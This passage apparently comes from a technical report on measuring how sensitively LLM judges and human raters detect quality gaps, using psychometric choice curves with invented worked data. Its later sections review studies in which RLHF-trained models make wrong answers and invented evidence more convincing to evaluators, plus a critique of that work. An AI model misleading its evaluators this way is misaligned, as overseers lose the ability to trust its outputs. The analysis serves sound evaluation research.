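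The three failed alterations show why constructed differences need a human check. Readers don't always find a text worse when it loses something listed as valuable in a specification. Zhang and Su could drop those pairs from their reference set, while the ladder has no such check. But their alterations have no common scale, so they can't replace the ladder for measuring a threshold.

#### How ties and split votes change a judge's score

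Zhang and Su tested LLM judges on the 114 natural pairs with at least four votes for one version. Some judges scored each text separately, and the researchers counted score differences within a set band as ties, which earned no credit. With no band, a judge using a written rubric matched the panel on 71.6% of pairs. Adding a band of half a point lowered its measured accuracy to 37.1%, even though its scores were the same.

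When the same model saw both texts and had to choose between them, it matched the panel on 85.1% of pairs in each of three runs. However, it gave the same answer all three times on only 70.2% of pairs. At least two-thirds of its mistakes were therefore on pairs where its answer varied. This suggests noise more than a fixed preference that conflicts with the panel's.

The 85.1% figure also excludes the 21 pairs that divided the panel most. If the judge had matched the majority on half of those, its accuracy on all 135 pairs would have been about 80%.

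## Fitting the choice curve: a worked data set

The two Qwen judges were almost perfect at the smallest gap on the checklist ladder, so the test could only put an upper limit on their thresholds. Measuring sensitivity takes pairs at several gaps, including some that the rater often gets wrong and some so large that the rater would get them wrong only through a lapse. An invented data set with a known answer shows how to make the estimate and where it can go wrong.

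### The data

Suppose an LLM judge compares pairs of programs. The reference measure of quality is a suite of 200 hidden unit tests, and a program earns one point for every 20 tests it passes. The developer picks 200 pairs at each of five gaps and shows the judge each pair once in each order, which gives 400 labels per gap and 2,000 in all. Two programs from the same model rarely differ by 80 tests, so the pairs with the widest gap probably have to come from different models.

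The invented judge follows a logistic choice curve with β = 1, λ = 0.1 and no position bias. Its accuracy at each gap exactly matches the curve, so the example has no sampling noise.

| Gap, in points | Gap, in tests | Accuracy | β inferred from this gap if lapses are ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5 | 55.6% | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 61.0% | 0.90 |
| 1 | 20 | 70.8% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 40 | 84.3% | 0.84 |
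| 4 | 80 | 93.4% | 0.66 |

The last column is ln(a/(1 − a))/δ, where a is the accuracy. It should be the same at every gap if the judge never lapses. On close pairs, the 10% lapse rate makes β look 10% too low. At a gap of 4, an attentive judge would get 1.8% of pairs wrong, but this one gets 6.6% wrong. A model with no lapse term can fit those extra errors only with a flatter curve.

### The likelihood

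The fit uses the signed gap, Δ, so that it can separate a preference for quality from a preference for a slot. For each label, let y be 1 if the judge chose the first response and 0 otherwise, and let P be the probability of choosing the first response under the choice curve:

P = λ/2 + (1 − λ)/(1 + e^(−β(Δ + b)))

The log-likelihood of the whole data set is then

ln L = Σ [y ln P + (1 − y) ln(1 − P)]

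A computer searches for the values of β, b and λ that make this sum as large as possible. Errors on the pairs with the widest gaps mostly determine λ. Any difference between the two orders on close pairs determines b. The rise in accuracy between those extremes determines β.

For the invented data, the search returns the true values, and the curvature of the log-likelihood around them gives standard errors of 0.11 for β, 0.06 for b and 0.035 for λ. These errors assume that all 2,000 labels are independent, but a real judge's two labels on the same pair may not be.

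Fixing λ at zero gives β = 0.76, with a 95% interval of 0.68 to 0.84 that excludes the true value of 1. The labels are about 28 times less probable under this fit than under the one with lapses.

Wichmann and Hill (2001) ran 672,000 simulated experiments to measure how much ignoring lapses matters in ordinary laboratory work. It lowered the estimated slope by up to 30%. The bias was largest when the experiment included easy trials, where the model predicts almost no errors. More data made the conclusions less trustworthy, because the intervals around the estimate shrank while the bias stayed the same size.

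Their remedy was to let λ vary within narrow limits, with error rates of up to 6% at wide gaps (λ = 0.12 in the notation used here). They thought an observer who lapsed more often than that needed encouragement or replacement. Those limits suit motivated volunteers in a vision laboratory, but paid annotators may lapse more often, and a limit of 0.12 could then make the sensitivity estimate too low.

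### Which pairs tell the most about β

If the rater never lapses and has no position bias, one label's information about β is

δ²p(1 − p)

where p is the accuracy at that gap. Adding up this quantity over all the labels and taking one over the square root gives the standard error of β. The formula contains a trade-off. A wider gap makes accuracy depend more on β, which raises δ², but once the rater gets nearly everything right, p(1 − p) shrinks towards zero and another correct answer reveals almost nothing.

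The table shows how much information one label provides when β = 1. The last two columns are for a rater with λ = 0.1, and each is calculated as if the other parameters were known.

| Gap | About β, no lapses | About β, λ = 0.1 | About b, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.203 |
| 0.5 | 0.059 | 0.047 | 0.188 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.151 | 0.151 |
| 2 | 0.420 | 0.269 | 0.067 |
| 2.4 | 0.439 | 0.248 | 0.043 |
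| 4 | 0.283 | 0.065 | 0.004 |

Without lapses, the best gap for estimating β is near βδ = 2.4, where accuracy is about 92%. One pair at that gap gives about as much information about β as 7.5 pairs at βδ = 0.5. With 400 labels, the standard error of β would be 0.08 at the wider gap and 0.21 at the narrower one.

Pairs that the rater gets right 92% of the time are better for estimating the rater's sensitivity, β, than pairs the rater gets right 60% of the time, because 60% accuracy is hard to tell apart from 58% or 62%, and those correspond to quite different sensitivities. Lapses reduce the best gap for estimating β to about 2, because they add errors unrelated to β on easy pairs.

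Pairs of equal quality give no information about β, but they are the best pairs for estimating position bias, so a small set of them is worth including.

The best gap depends on β, which the experiment is meant to estimate, but a pilot of a few hundred labels usually gives a good enough estimate to choose sensible gaps. Spreading the remaining labels over several gaps is somewhat less efficient than putting them all at the best one, but the developer needs more than one gap to check whether the curve has the right shape.

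### Why λ needs very wide gaps

A sensible-looking experiment can fail to measure the lapse rate. *Oh, that pesky lapse rate*, a documentation page for the Palamedes curve-fitting toolbox, gives an example with 3,000 simulated trials. The simulated observer never lapsed, but its accuracy at the highest of five stimulus levels was only 85%. The best-fitting curve had an error rate of 6.6% at wide gaps (λ = 0.13 in the notation used here). Curves with error rates of 0% and 10% fitted about as well, because all three were nearly identical over the tested range and separated only beyond it.

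The same thing happens with the invented judge. The table shows the standard errors for three ways of allocating 2,000 labels, with the labels divided equally among the gaps.

| Gaps | β | λ | 75% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.098 |
| 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 | 0.11 | 0.035 | 0.095 |
| 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 8 | 0.08 | 0.022 | 0.091 |

If no pair has a gap wider than 2, the labels fit both a judge who is always attentive and one who answers a third of the comparisons at random. Adding pairs at a gap of 8, where the answer is obvious, cuts the standard error of β by almost three-quarters. Those pairs contain almost no direct information about β, but they show how often the judge answers at random (λ), which makes it possible to estimate β more precisely from the other labels.

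The threshold hardly changes however the fit divides the errors between low sensitivity and lapses, because the labels near 75% accuracy determine it. A developer can therefore estimate the gap the judge needs for 75% accuracy without including pairs with very wide gaps, but needs those pairs to predict accuracy at other gaps.

In *The Lapse Rate Revisited* (2012), Nicolaas Prins repeated Wichmann and Hill's simulations. He confirmed that assuming no lapses causes bias, but found that letting λ vary as they suggested still left significant bias in both thresholds and slopes. Wichmann and Hill themselves reported that their estimates of λ were poor. This didn't concern them, because psychologists usually want the threshold and slope and treat lapses as a nuisance. For preference labels, λ itself matters because it limits how accurate the labels can be.

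The Palamedes Toolbox recommends "free trials", which serve the same purpose as easy golden questions. In its example, *Simple single-condition Bayesian fit of psychometric function*, 65 of the 240 trials are at a level more than twice as high as the next highest. Another option is to estimate one lapse rate across several conditions, such as different kinds of prompt. That works if the rater lapses equally often in all of them, which is a fair assumption when lapses come from blinking but a weaker one when annotators guess on hard tasks.

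Errors on the easiest pairs in a data set aren't necessarily all lapses. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* counts errors as lapses only if they would remain however strong the stimulus was, because low sensitivity can also cause errors on the easiest items tested. In the invented data, the judge gets about 26 of the 400 labels wrong at a gap of 4. About 20 of these are lapses, and the other six or seven are ordinary misjudgments.

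### Checking the fit and reporting the threshold

The first check is to plot the observed accuracy at each gap against the fitted curve. For the fit without lapses, the curve runs below the data at the four narrower gaps and above them at the widest one:

| Gap | Observed accuracy | Fit with λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 55.6% | 54.7% |
| 0.5 | 61.0% | 59.4% |
| 1 | 70.8% | 68.1% |
| 2 | 84.3% | 82.0% |
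| 4 | 93.4% | 95.4% |

The deviance, a standard measure of misfit, is twice the difference in log-likelihood between a model that matches every observed proportion exactly and the fitted curve. Here it is 6.7 with four degrees of freedom, and chance would produce a value at least that large about 15% of the time. A general test of fit would therefore not reject this curve, even though its slope is a quarter too low. But directly comparing the fits with and without λ gives a p-value of about 0.01.

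Real data sets of this size would also contain sampling noise. With that noise, the general test would detect the missing lapse term about half the time, and the direct comparison would detect it about three-quarters of the time. In *Applying the Model-Comparison Approach to Test Specific Research Hypotheses in Psychophysical Research*, Prins and Kingdom (2018) observe that formal comparisons of this kind are relatively uncommon in psychophysics, where researchers tend to judge a pattern of estimates by eye.

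Wichmann and Hill also warn that the usual chi-squared tables can be wrong for small data sets. They recommend simulating many data sets from the fitted curve and checking how often the simulated deviance exceeds the deviance of the real data. If the real data scatter more than the simulations even though the curve has the right shape, the labels may not be independent. *Psignifit*, a free toolbox from the University of Tübingen, has a model for such data that gives wider intervals.

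Dropping raters whose choices fit the curve poorly is risky. *Increased influence of prior choices on perceptual decisions in autism* used a symmetric curve like the one here and kept only participants for whom it explained enough of the variation in choices. This is a reasonable way to find people who didn't follow the instructions, but an insensitive rater's choices barely change with the gap, so the curve can't explain much of their variation even if it is exactly right. Applied to annotators, this filter would remove the least sensitive ones and make the rest look typical of the whole group.

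With lapses in the model, the 75% threshold is

(1/β) ln[(0.75 − λ/2)/(0.25 − λ/2)]

which is 1.25 points for the invented judge, or about 25 tests. (If λ is 0.5 or more, the judge never reaches 75%.) Setting λ to zero in this formula but keeping β = 1 gives 1.10, the threshold the judge would have if it always paid attention. Wichmann and Hill report thresholds of the second kind, so a paper needs to state which one it means.

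The threshold depends on two uncertain estimates whose errors are correlated, so its interval has to be calculated separately. *Modeling Psychophysical Data in R* (Balestrucci, Mezzetti and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to do this. The delta method approximates the threshold's variance from the variances and correlation of the two estimates. For the invented data, it gives a 95% interval of 1.07 to 1.44. The bootstrap generates many new data sets, refits the curve to each and gets the interval from the spread of the resulting thresholds. Wichmann and Hill (2001) devote a companion paper to this method.

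For preference labels, the safest bootstrap resamples whole pairs, keeping the labels from both orders together. If the judge makes the same mistake in both orders, the two labels contain less information than two independent ones, and resampling labels individually would make the interval too narrow. Kuss, Jäkel and Wichmann (2005) favour Bayesian intervals, which performed better in their comparison than maximum likelihood with a bootstrap.

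### When the measured gap is wrong

The calculations so far assume that the tests measure quality perfectly. Suppose instead that the measured gap is the true gap plus random error, and that the true gap and the error are both normally distributed. Let V be the variance of the true gaps, and let r be the reliability of the measure, which is the share of the variance in measured gaps that comes from variation in the true gaps.

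Among pairs with a measured gap of M, the average true gap is only rM, because many of the widest measured gaps are partly luck. The true gaps also vary around that average, with variance V(1 − r). A rater with a normal choice curve, no bias and no lapses will therefore appear to have a slope of

βr/√(1 + β²V(1 − r))

The r in the numerator comes from the exaggerated gaps, and the square root comes from the variation around the average. The table shows the result when V = 1 for an ordinary rater and a much more sensitive one.

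| Reliability, r | Apparent slope, true β = 1 | Apparent slope, true β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.86 | 1.96 |
| 0.8 | 0.73 | 1.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.64 |

At r = 0.5, the first rater seems to need a gap almost 2.5 times as wide as it really needs. The more sensitive rater's slope shrinks by a larger proportion at every level of reliability. At r = 0.8, a rater who is three times as sensitive looks only twice as sensitive, and even a perfect rater would have an apparent slope of 1.79. A noisy reference measure therefore hides differences between good raters more than differences between poor ones.

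Collecting more labels doesn't help, and neither does choosing pairs with wide measured gaps, because those are the gaps most likely to be exaggerated. What helps is a better measure or an estimate of r. If a is the apparent slope, the true one is

β = a/√(r² − a²V(1 − r))

with V equal to r times the variance of the measured gaps. The correction depends heavily on r when r is low. In the example with r = 0.5, a developer who believed that r was 0.6 would calculate a β of 0.77 instead of 1.

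The reliability also has to be calculated for differences between responses to the same prompt. Suppose a panel's scores have a variance of 4 from differences between prompts, 1 from differences between responses to the same prompt and 0.5 from error. Across the whole data set, the reliability is 5/5.5, or 0.91. For two responses to one prompt, the differences between prompts cancel, and the reliability is 1/1.5, or 0.67. Published reliabilities are often calculated across the whole data set.

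### Choosing a reference measure

Random error always flattens the curve in this model, but other kinds of error have different effects, which depend on where the measure comes from.

Unit tests are the most independent of the usual options because a rater's taste for length or confident wording doesn't affect their results. They are also easy to repeat. But they measure only whether code works, and the steps in the score may be uneven, since one bug can fail 40 tests at once. Mistakes in the tests can also look like lapses by the judge. If the suite names the wrong winner in 5% of pairs at every gap, a judge that never lapses has a measured accuracy of 0.05 + 0.9p, where p is its true accuracy, which is the same curve as for λ = 0.1. The labels can't distinguish the two explanations, but someone could read the 26 answers marked wrong at the widest gap to check whether the judge or the test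 suite was mistaken.

Expert panels can judge almost anything, including qualities that no test covers. Their main problem is noise, which averaging reduces. If one expert's scores have a reliability of 0.5 and the experts' errors are independent, the mean of four experts has a reliability of 0.8 and the mean of nine has 0.9. For the rater with β = 1, the apparent slope rises from 0.41 with one expert to 0.73 with four, but only to 0.86 with nine. Experts may also share a preference for something other than quality, which averaging doesn't remove.

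**Seeded errors** let the developer control the gap, as on the checklist ladder. The developer usually knows which response is better, since adding a bug makes a program worse, but is less sure of the size of the gap because each added error may not lower quality by the same amount. Raters may also spot artificial errors more easily than a model's own mistakes, in which case β would be too high for ordinary pairs.

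Reward models can score any number of responses at almost no cost. However, they learn from preference labels, so their errors may match the rater's, and shared errors make the rater seem more accurate. With r = 0.5, β = 1 and V = 1 as before, the apparent slope is 0.41 if the reward model's errors are unrelated to the rater's. It rises to 0.80 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 1.46 if the correlation is 0.8, which is steeper than the true slope. Since nobody knows the correlation, the estimated slope could be too shallow or too steep.

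A reward model can still help find candidate pairs with a range of quality gaps for experts or tests to score. For code, unit tests seem the best starting point. For most other responses, a developer probably needs a panel for the main estimate and some pairs with seeded errors large enough that choosing the wrong response indicates a lapse.

### Pooling unlike raters

Human annotators rarely label enough pairs to fit a separate curve for each, so one option is to fit a single curve to everyone's labels. Suppose two annotators label equal numbers of pairs at the same five gaps. One has β = 0.5 and the other has β = 2, and neither ever lapses.

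| Gap | Less sensitive rater | More sensitive rater | Pooled accuracy | β inferred from pooled accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 53.1% | 62.2% | 57.7% | 1.24 |
| 0.5 | 56.2% | 73.1% | 64.7% | 1.21 |
| 1 | 62.2% | 88.1% | 75.2% | 1.11 |
| 2 | 73.1% | 98.2% | 85.7% | 0.89 |
| 4 | 88.1% | 100.0% | 94.0% | 0.69 |

The last column falls as the gap widens, as it did for the judge that lapsed. Fitting a single curve gives a β of about 1.2 and a λ of about 11%, although there were no lapses. The curve is within two percentage points of the pooled accuracy at every gap, so a test of fit with 400 labels per gap would rarely reject it. A developer might conclude that the annotators are careless when one of them finds the task harder.

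Opposite position biases are another problem. If one rater has b = 1, another has b = −1 and both have β = 1, the pooled labels show no position bias but lower sensitivity, with an apparent β of 0.79 at a gap of half a point.

Pooling also makes the estimates look more precise than they are. Mezzetti, Ryan and colleagues (2023) write in *Bayesian hierarchical models and prior elicitation for fitting psychometric functions* that an ordinary fit to several people's responses gives invalid standard errors, because it treats differences between people like variation within one person. Suppose annotators' sensitivities have a standard deviation of 0.3. With ten annotators, the standard error of the average sensitivity can't fall below about 0.095, however many pairs each one labels. With enough labels, an ordinary fit would give a much smaller figure.

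Rater-level effects address both problems. Each rater i gets a separate β and b, and the model assumes that these come from a common distribution whose mean and spread it also estimates. For example:

- ln β_i is normal with mean μ and standard deviation τ. (Working with the logarithm keeps β positive.)
- b_i is normal with its own mean and standard deviation.
- λ_i comes from a distribution between 0 and 1.

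The model's estimate for a rater with thousands of labels is close to what a separate fit would give, but the estimate for a rater with 30 labels is much closer to the group's average, because 30 labels are too few to support an extreme value. The model also estimates how much raters differ, which helps a developer decide whether to train the weakest raters or collect more votes per pair.

Mezzetti and colleagues fitted a model of this kind, without a lapse term, to data from nine people who judged which of two moving surfaces felt faster, with 560 trials each. Balestrucci and colleagues point out that standard regression tools for such data fix the top of the curve at 100%, and they provide code for a Bayesian version that gives each observer separate upper and lower limits.

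Adding a lapse rate to the model doesn't always change the conclusions. *Path integration from optic flow and the role of eye movements* reports a refit with a lapse rate for each participant. The estimated thresholds shifted slightly, but the differences between conditions stayed the same. That is more likely when participants lapse rarely and about equally often in every condition.

### Pairs with the same gap can differ in difficulty

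The choice curve treats all pairs with the same gap as equally hard, even though some differences are easier to spot than others. To allow for this, a model can add a term u for each pair inside the normal curve, positive if the pair makes the better response easy to recognize and negative if it hides it. If u varies between pairs with standard deviation σ_u, the curve averaged over pairs has a slope of

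β/√(1 + σ_u²)

For σ_u = 1, that is 71% of the slope for a typical pair. One label per pair isn't enough to estimate σ_u, because a hard pair and an unlucky judgment look identical. Repeated labels on the same pair can separate the two. A judge that is right 75% of the time at some gap might be right 75% of the time on every pair, or always right on three-quarters of the pairs and always wrong on the rest. In the second case, taking a majority vote over repeated calls would not improve accuracy.

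Psychologists developed item response theory to handle questions of varying difficulty in school and aptitude tests. The theory's simplest version, the Rasch model, gives the probability of a correct answer as a logistic function of the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. Researchers applied related models to LLM judges in 2026, but those judges rated single responses instead of pairs.

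Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, estimate a hidden quality for each response from a judge's ratings. The probability of a rating of k or higher is

1/(1 + e^(−α(θ − t_k)))

where θ is the hidden quality, t_k is the quality at which the judge is equally likely to rate above or below that level, and α is the steepness, which plays the same part as β. They give each judge the same instructions in four versions: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with some synonyms. Each version has its own α and t_k. This is a useful precaution for pairwise judges too, since a sensitivity measured with one prompt may not hold for another.

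Choi and colleagues also calculate a reliability like r, the share of variance in estimated quality that isn't measurement error, and follow the convention that 0.7 is acceptable. For the calculation above, 0.7 is not very good, because it would make a β of 1 look like 0.61. And because θ comes from the judge's own ratings, a judge that consistently rewards length could have a high reliability. Choi and colleagues compare judges with people only in a second phase, after checking that the judges are consistent.

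Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, show how far consistency and agreement with people can diverge. They compared eight human raters with 17 open-weight models on 1,600 news summaries, each rated for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. Their model explains each rating by the summary's overall quality, the rater's severity, the severity of the criterion and the difficulty of reaching each point on the scale. (Severity wouldn't matter in a paired comparison, because a strict rater marks down both responses.)

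The estimated quality scores had a reliability of 0.86 for the human panel and 0.95 for the LLM panel, but the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.37. Random error can't explain such a low correlation, because correcting for it with the usual formula raises the correlation only to about 0.41. Used as a reference measure, the LLM panel would rank many summaries differently from people despite its high reliability.

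For each summary and criterion, Cong and colleagues then averaged the distance between the actual ratings and the model's predictions, and called the result residual hardness. The rank correlations in the table show that hardness scores for people and LLMs were only weakly related. If difficulty depended only on the summary and its quality, both should find the same cases hard.

| Panels compared | Overall quality | Residual hardness, by summary and criterion |
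|---|---|---|
| All humans, all 17 LLMs | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| All humans, seven LLMs with at least 7 billion parameters | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| Three experts, the same seven LLMs | 0.69 | 0.09 |

The last row shows that the experts and the larger models had trouble with different cases, even though they agreed fairly well about quality. A case counts as hard here if it was above its panel's median. For factual consistency, 75% of the ratings were hard for the LLMs and 51% for the people. For coherence, 35% were hard for the LLMs and 57% for the people.

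Some of this apparent difficulty may reflect poor model fit. The model gives each summary a single quality score for all four criteria, so a well-written summary with a factual error will get ratings far from the predictions even if every rater spots the error immediately. Cong and colleagues acknowledge that the residuals can reflect poor fit as well as disagreement. The LLMs were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters, so stronger judges might have less trouble with facts.

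If the pattern carries over to pairs, a one-point gap on a quality scale could be easy for a person and hard for an LLM judge when the difference is factual, and the reverse when it is organizational. A developer could then fit separate curves for different kinds of difference, or collect repeated labels and add a term for each pair. Features of the text may help sort the pairs in advance. Cong and colleagues used features such as length and the number of digits and negations to predict which cases would be easy for people but hard for LLMs, with only moderate success. Given one such case and one other case, their main classifier ranked them correctly 63% of the time.

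## Before and after reinforcement learning: worse raters or closer pairs?

Suppose 75% of the labels on a model's responses are correct. The developer trains the model on those labels, the same people label new pairs from the trained model, and accuracy falls to 65%. There are three main explanations, which can also occur together:

- **Closer pairs.** Training narrowed the model's quality spread, so more of its pairs are nearly tied.
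- **Less sensitive raters.** People have become tired or rushed, or the new responses are harder to read.
- **Misleading features.** The model now writes in ways that make worse responses look better, for example by inventing quotations to support a wrong answer.

A developer who wrongly blames the raters may retrain people who are doing as well as before. Overlooking a feature of the responses that misleads raters is worse, because the next reward model will learn to reward it.

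### Three ways to lose ten points

Suppose the quality spread is one point and the noise in a rater's impression of a single response is also one point. Then k = 1, and the formula for same-policy pairs gives an accuracy of 75%. If training halves the spread and the raters stay exactly the same, k falls to 0.5 and accuracy to about 65%. The share of pairs with a gap below half a point rises from 28% to 52%. (Direct evidence that training narrows the quality spread is scarce, as an earlier section explains.)

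Doubling the raters' noise while keeping the spread fixed also gives k = 0.5, and so the same 65% accuracy. Average accuracy also falls to about 65% if the spread and noise keep their original values but the worse response in every pair has a misleading feature that adds 0.47 points to the raters' impression of it.

The table shows accuracy at particular gaps in each case.

| Gap, in points | Before training | After, closer pairs | After, noisier raters | After, misleading feature |
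|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 57% | 57% | 54% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 64% | 57% | 51% |
| 1 | 76% | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 2 | 92% | 92% | 76% | 86% |
| All pairs | 75% | 65% | 65% | 65% |

Closer pairs change only the mix of quality gaps and leave accuracy at each gap the same, while noisier raters lower accuracy at every gap. With a reference measure of quality, the developer can tell which has happened by comparing accuracy on pairs with equal gaps or by fitting a choice curve to each set of pairs.

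The developer can also calculate how much of the fall in accuracy is due to closer pairs. To do this, they take the accuracy at each gap before training and average it over the gaps found after training. In the example this gives 65%, the same as the measured accuracy, so closer pairs explain the whole fall. If the measured accuracy had been 60%, closer pairs would explain ten of the 15 points, and the other five would have some other cause.

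### Two problems with matching gaps

Noise in the reference measure flattens the apparent choice curve, and the flattening is greater when pairs are closer, so raters who haven't changed can look less sensitive after training. In the earlier example with a reliability of 0.8, a rater with a true β of 1 had an apparent slope of 0.73. Halving the spread doesn't change the measurement error, so reliability drops to 0.5 and the same rater's apparent slope drops to 0.47. The developer therefore has to estimate reliability separately for each set of pairs.

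Accuracy at matched gaps can fall even if the raters are as good as before, because training may remove obvious mistakes and leave subtle ones, which would make a one-point gap harder to see. To check, the developer can mix some old pairs in with the new ones without telling the raters which are which. If accuracy on the old pairs is the same as before, the raters haven't got worse, and the new responses must be the cause. If the original raters might remember the old pairs, different people should label them.

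### Accuracy below 50%

Low sensitivity, lapses and position bias can't push expected accuracy below 50% at any gap, provided that the better response comes first as often as second. Averaged over both orders, accuracy is

λ/2 + (1 − λ) × ½[F(β(δ + b)) + F(β(δ − b))]

Because F is symmetric, the expression in square brackets equals 1 + F(β(b + δ)) − F(β(b − δ)). F never decreases, so this expression is at least 1 and accuracy is at least ½. If raters pick the better response in only 40% of a group of pairs, and the shortfall isn't due to chance, something about those pairs favours the worse response.

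The developer has to choose the group before looking at the labels, since a group chosen because raters got its pairs wrong will score below 50% by construction. The group also has to be fairly large. With independent labels, the developer needs about 200 pairs for an 80% chance of distinguishing a true accuracy of 40% from 50%, and about 780 if the true accuracy is 45%.

The reference measure may also be at fault. Random errors in it pull measured accuracy towards 50% but not past it, as long as the measure is right more often than wrong. A measure that systematically ignores something valuable can push accuracy lower. For example, if unit tests don't check whether a program is secure, raters who have good reason to prefer secure programs could score below 50%.

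Accuracy above 50% doesn't rule out misleading features. In the table, accuracy averages 65% overall and is below 50% only at quality gaps under 0.47 points, where the feature outweighs the difference in quality. A feature that appears equally often on better and worse responses acts like position bias, except that raters favor the response with the feature instead of the one in a particular slot. It lowers accuracy but can't take the average below 50%.

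### More convincing wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested people's judgments of model outputs before and after training, using two tasks with known answers:

- **Reading.** The model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, hired through Upwork, each had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them.
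- **Programming.** The model wrote a Python program. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program to decide whether it was correct, and could run it on tests of their own.

The team trained one version of the reading model with a reward model built for the task and another with a reward model built from preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest unit tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people often relied on a few simple tests.

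After training, the models were hardly more correct, but evaluators approved their outputs more often. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval rate | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
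| Wrong outputs approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Using the same questions for the last row controls well for difficulty in the reading task. Each question had only two possible answers, so both versions of the model must have argued for the same wrong one, and only the argument changed. The control is weaker for programming, where one wrong program may fail a single test and another may fail them all. In one of the paper's examples, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and the earlier model's passed 58.3%, but only the trained model's program passed all the evaluator's own tests.

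Worse or lazier evaluators are an unlikely explanation. The evaluators didn't know which version had written an output, and in the three settings, 71%, 76% and 90% of them made more errors on the trained model's outputs. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model. On programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

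The evaluators' comments and the programs suggest two causes. The trained programming model wrote more complicated code with fewer helper functions, which would make quality harder to judge. Its wrong programs also often passed every test an evaluator wrote, so they looked correct. In the reading task, evaluators found the trained model's invented evidence more convincing, and its arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less often.

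### Were the evaluators just readier to approve?

Wen and colleagues' evaluators saw one output at a time, so they could make more errors just by becoming more willing to approve outputs, even if they got no worse at telling right from wrong.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, separated these two possibilities for LLM overseers, models that accept or reject another model's work. Five overseers checked restaurant recommendations, some of which came with an account of the steps supposedly taken to verify them. As the accounts became more detailed, overall accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, but d′ didn't fall. The overseers still caught practically every bad recommendation, while rejecting 60% of the good ones instead of 39%. They had become readier to reject. (With almost every error caught, d′ is imprecise, and the evidence against each bad recommendation was always visible,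 so the study doesn't cover hidden errors.)

Wen and colleagues' results allow a rough version of the same check. Approving an output raises the approval rate, and it also raises the error rate if the output is wrong or lowers it if the output is right. If the model's correctness didn't change, half the sum of the changes in the two rates is the increase in wrong outputs approved, and half the difference (approval minus error) is the increase in right outputs approved.

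| Change, as a share of all outputs | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs approved | +10.8 points | +8.4 points | +14.4 points |
| Right outputs approved | −4.8 points | +1.0 point | about 0 |

Practically all the extra approvals went to wrong outputs. If evaluators had only become more trusting, they would have approved more right outputs too, so they got worse at telling the trained model's right outputs from its wrong ones. These figures probably have sampling errors of a few points, and a two-point change in correctness would shift each by one point, but neither seems large enough to reverse the conclusion.

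With the task-specific reward, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the reading outputs, which may be worse than chance. The model was right about 52% of the time before training, according to Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, and training barely changed that, so someone who approved every output would have been wrong only about 48% of the time. This suggests that something about the outputs led evaluators towards the wrong answers. But with 250 questions, 58.5% is only about 2.7 standard errors above 50%, and the team reweighted the sample to match the full set of questions, which adds uncertainty.

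### Was the training realistic?

Wen and colleagues presented their method as a standard RLHF pipeline, but Chandna and colleagues examined the code and disagreed. During training, the reading model received only the start of each passage, and the reward model received none of it. By an estimate made with GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. Training therefore gave the model plenty of opportunity to learn to sound convincing but little chance to learn which answer was right.

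Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the general reward model. They gave the full passage to both models, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can handle longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. The share of correct answers rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, the model did little better than chance, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. Shortening the passages therefore seems to explain most of the failure to learn, but the choice of model or the prompts must also have contributed to the original fall in accuracy.

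The rerun covered one of the three settings and involved no human evaluators. For programming, Chandna and colleagues found that the code cut off roughly 30% to 35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. They would be "somewhat surprised" if these limits explained most of the effect there. They also report that the original team regards limited information as a realistic part of the design, although the paper doesn't mention it.

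This makes the study poor evidence of how much ordinary RLHF lowers the accuracy of human judgments, though it doesn't change the finding that wrong answers fooled people more often after training. Training is less likely to make a model good at defending wrong answers if the model can find the right ones. Wen and colleagues' follow-up fits this explanation. When they rewarded correctness, the models answered correctly more often, and false approvals rose much less than they had with the flawed rewards.

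### An effect on raters, not an intention

Even accuracy clearly below chance would show only that a feature of the responses leads raters to choose the worse one, not that the model was trying to fool anyone. If raters tend to reward confident quotations, training makes confident quotations more common, whether or not anything in the model represents the rater's beliefs. Wen and colleagues use "unintended" to mean that the *developers* didn't set out to produce misleading outputs.

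In the position paper *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue that behaviour alone is often not enough to tell why a model produced a deceptive-looking output. The same output could come from an ambiguous instruction, role-play, a habit that training rewarded or a real internal goal.

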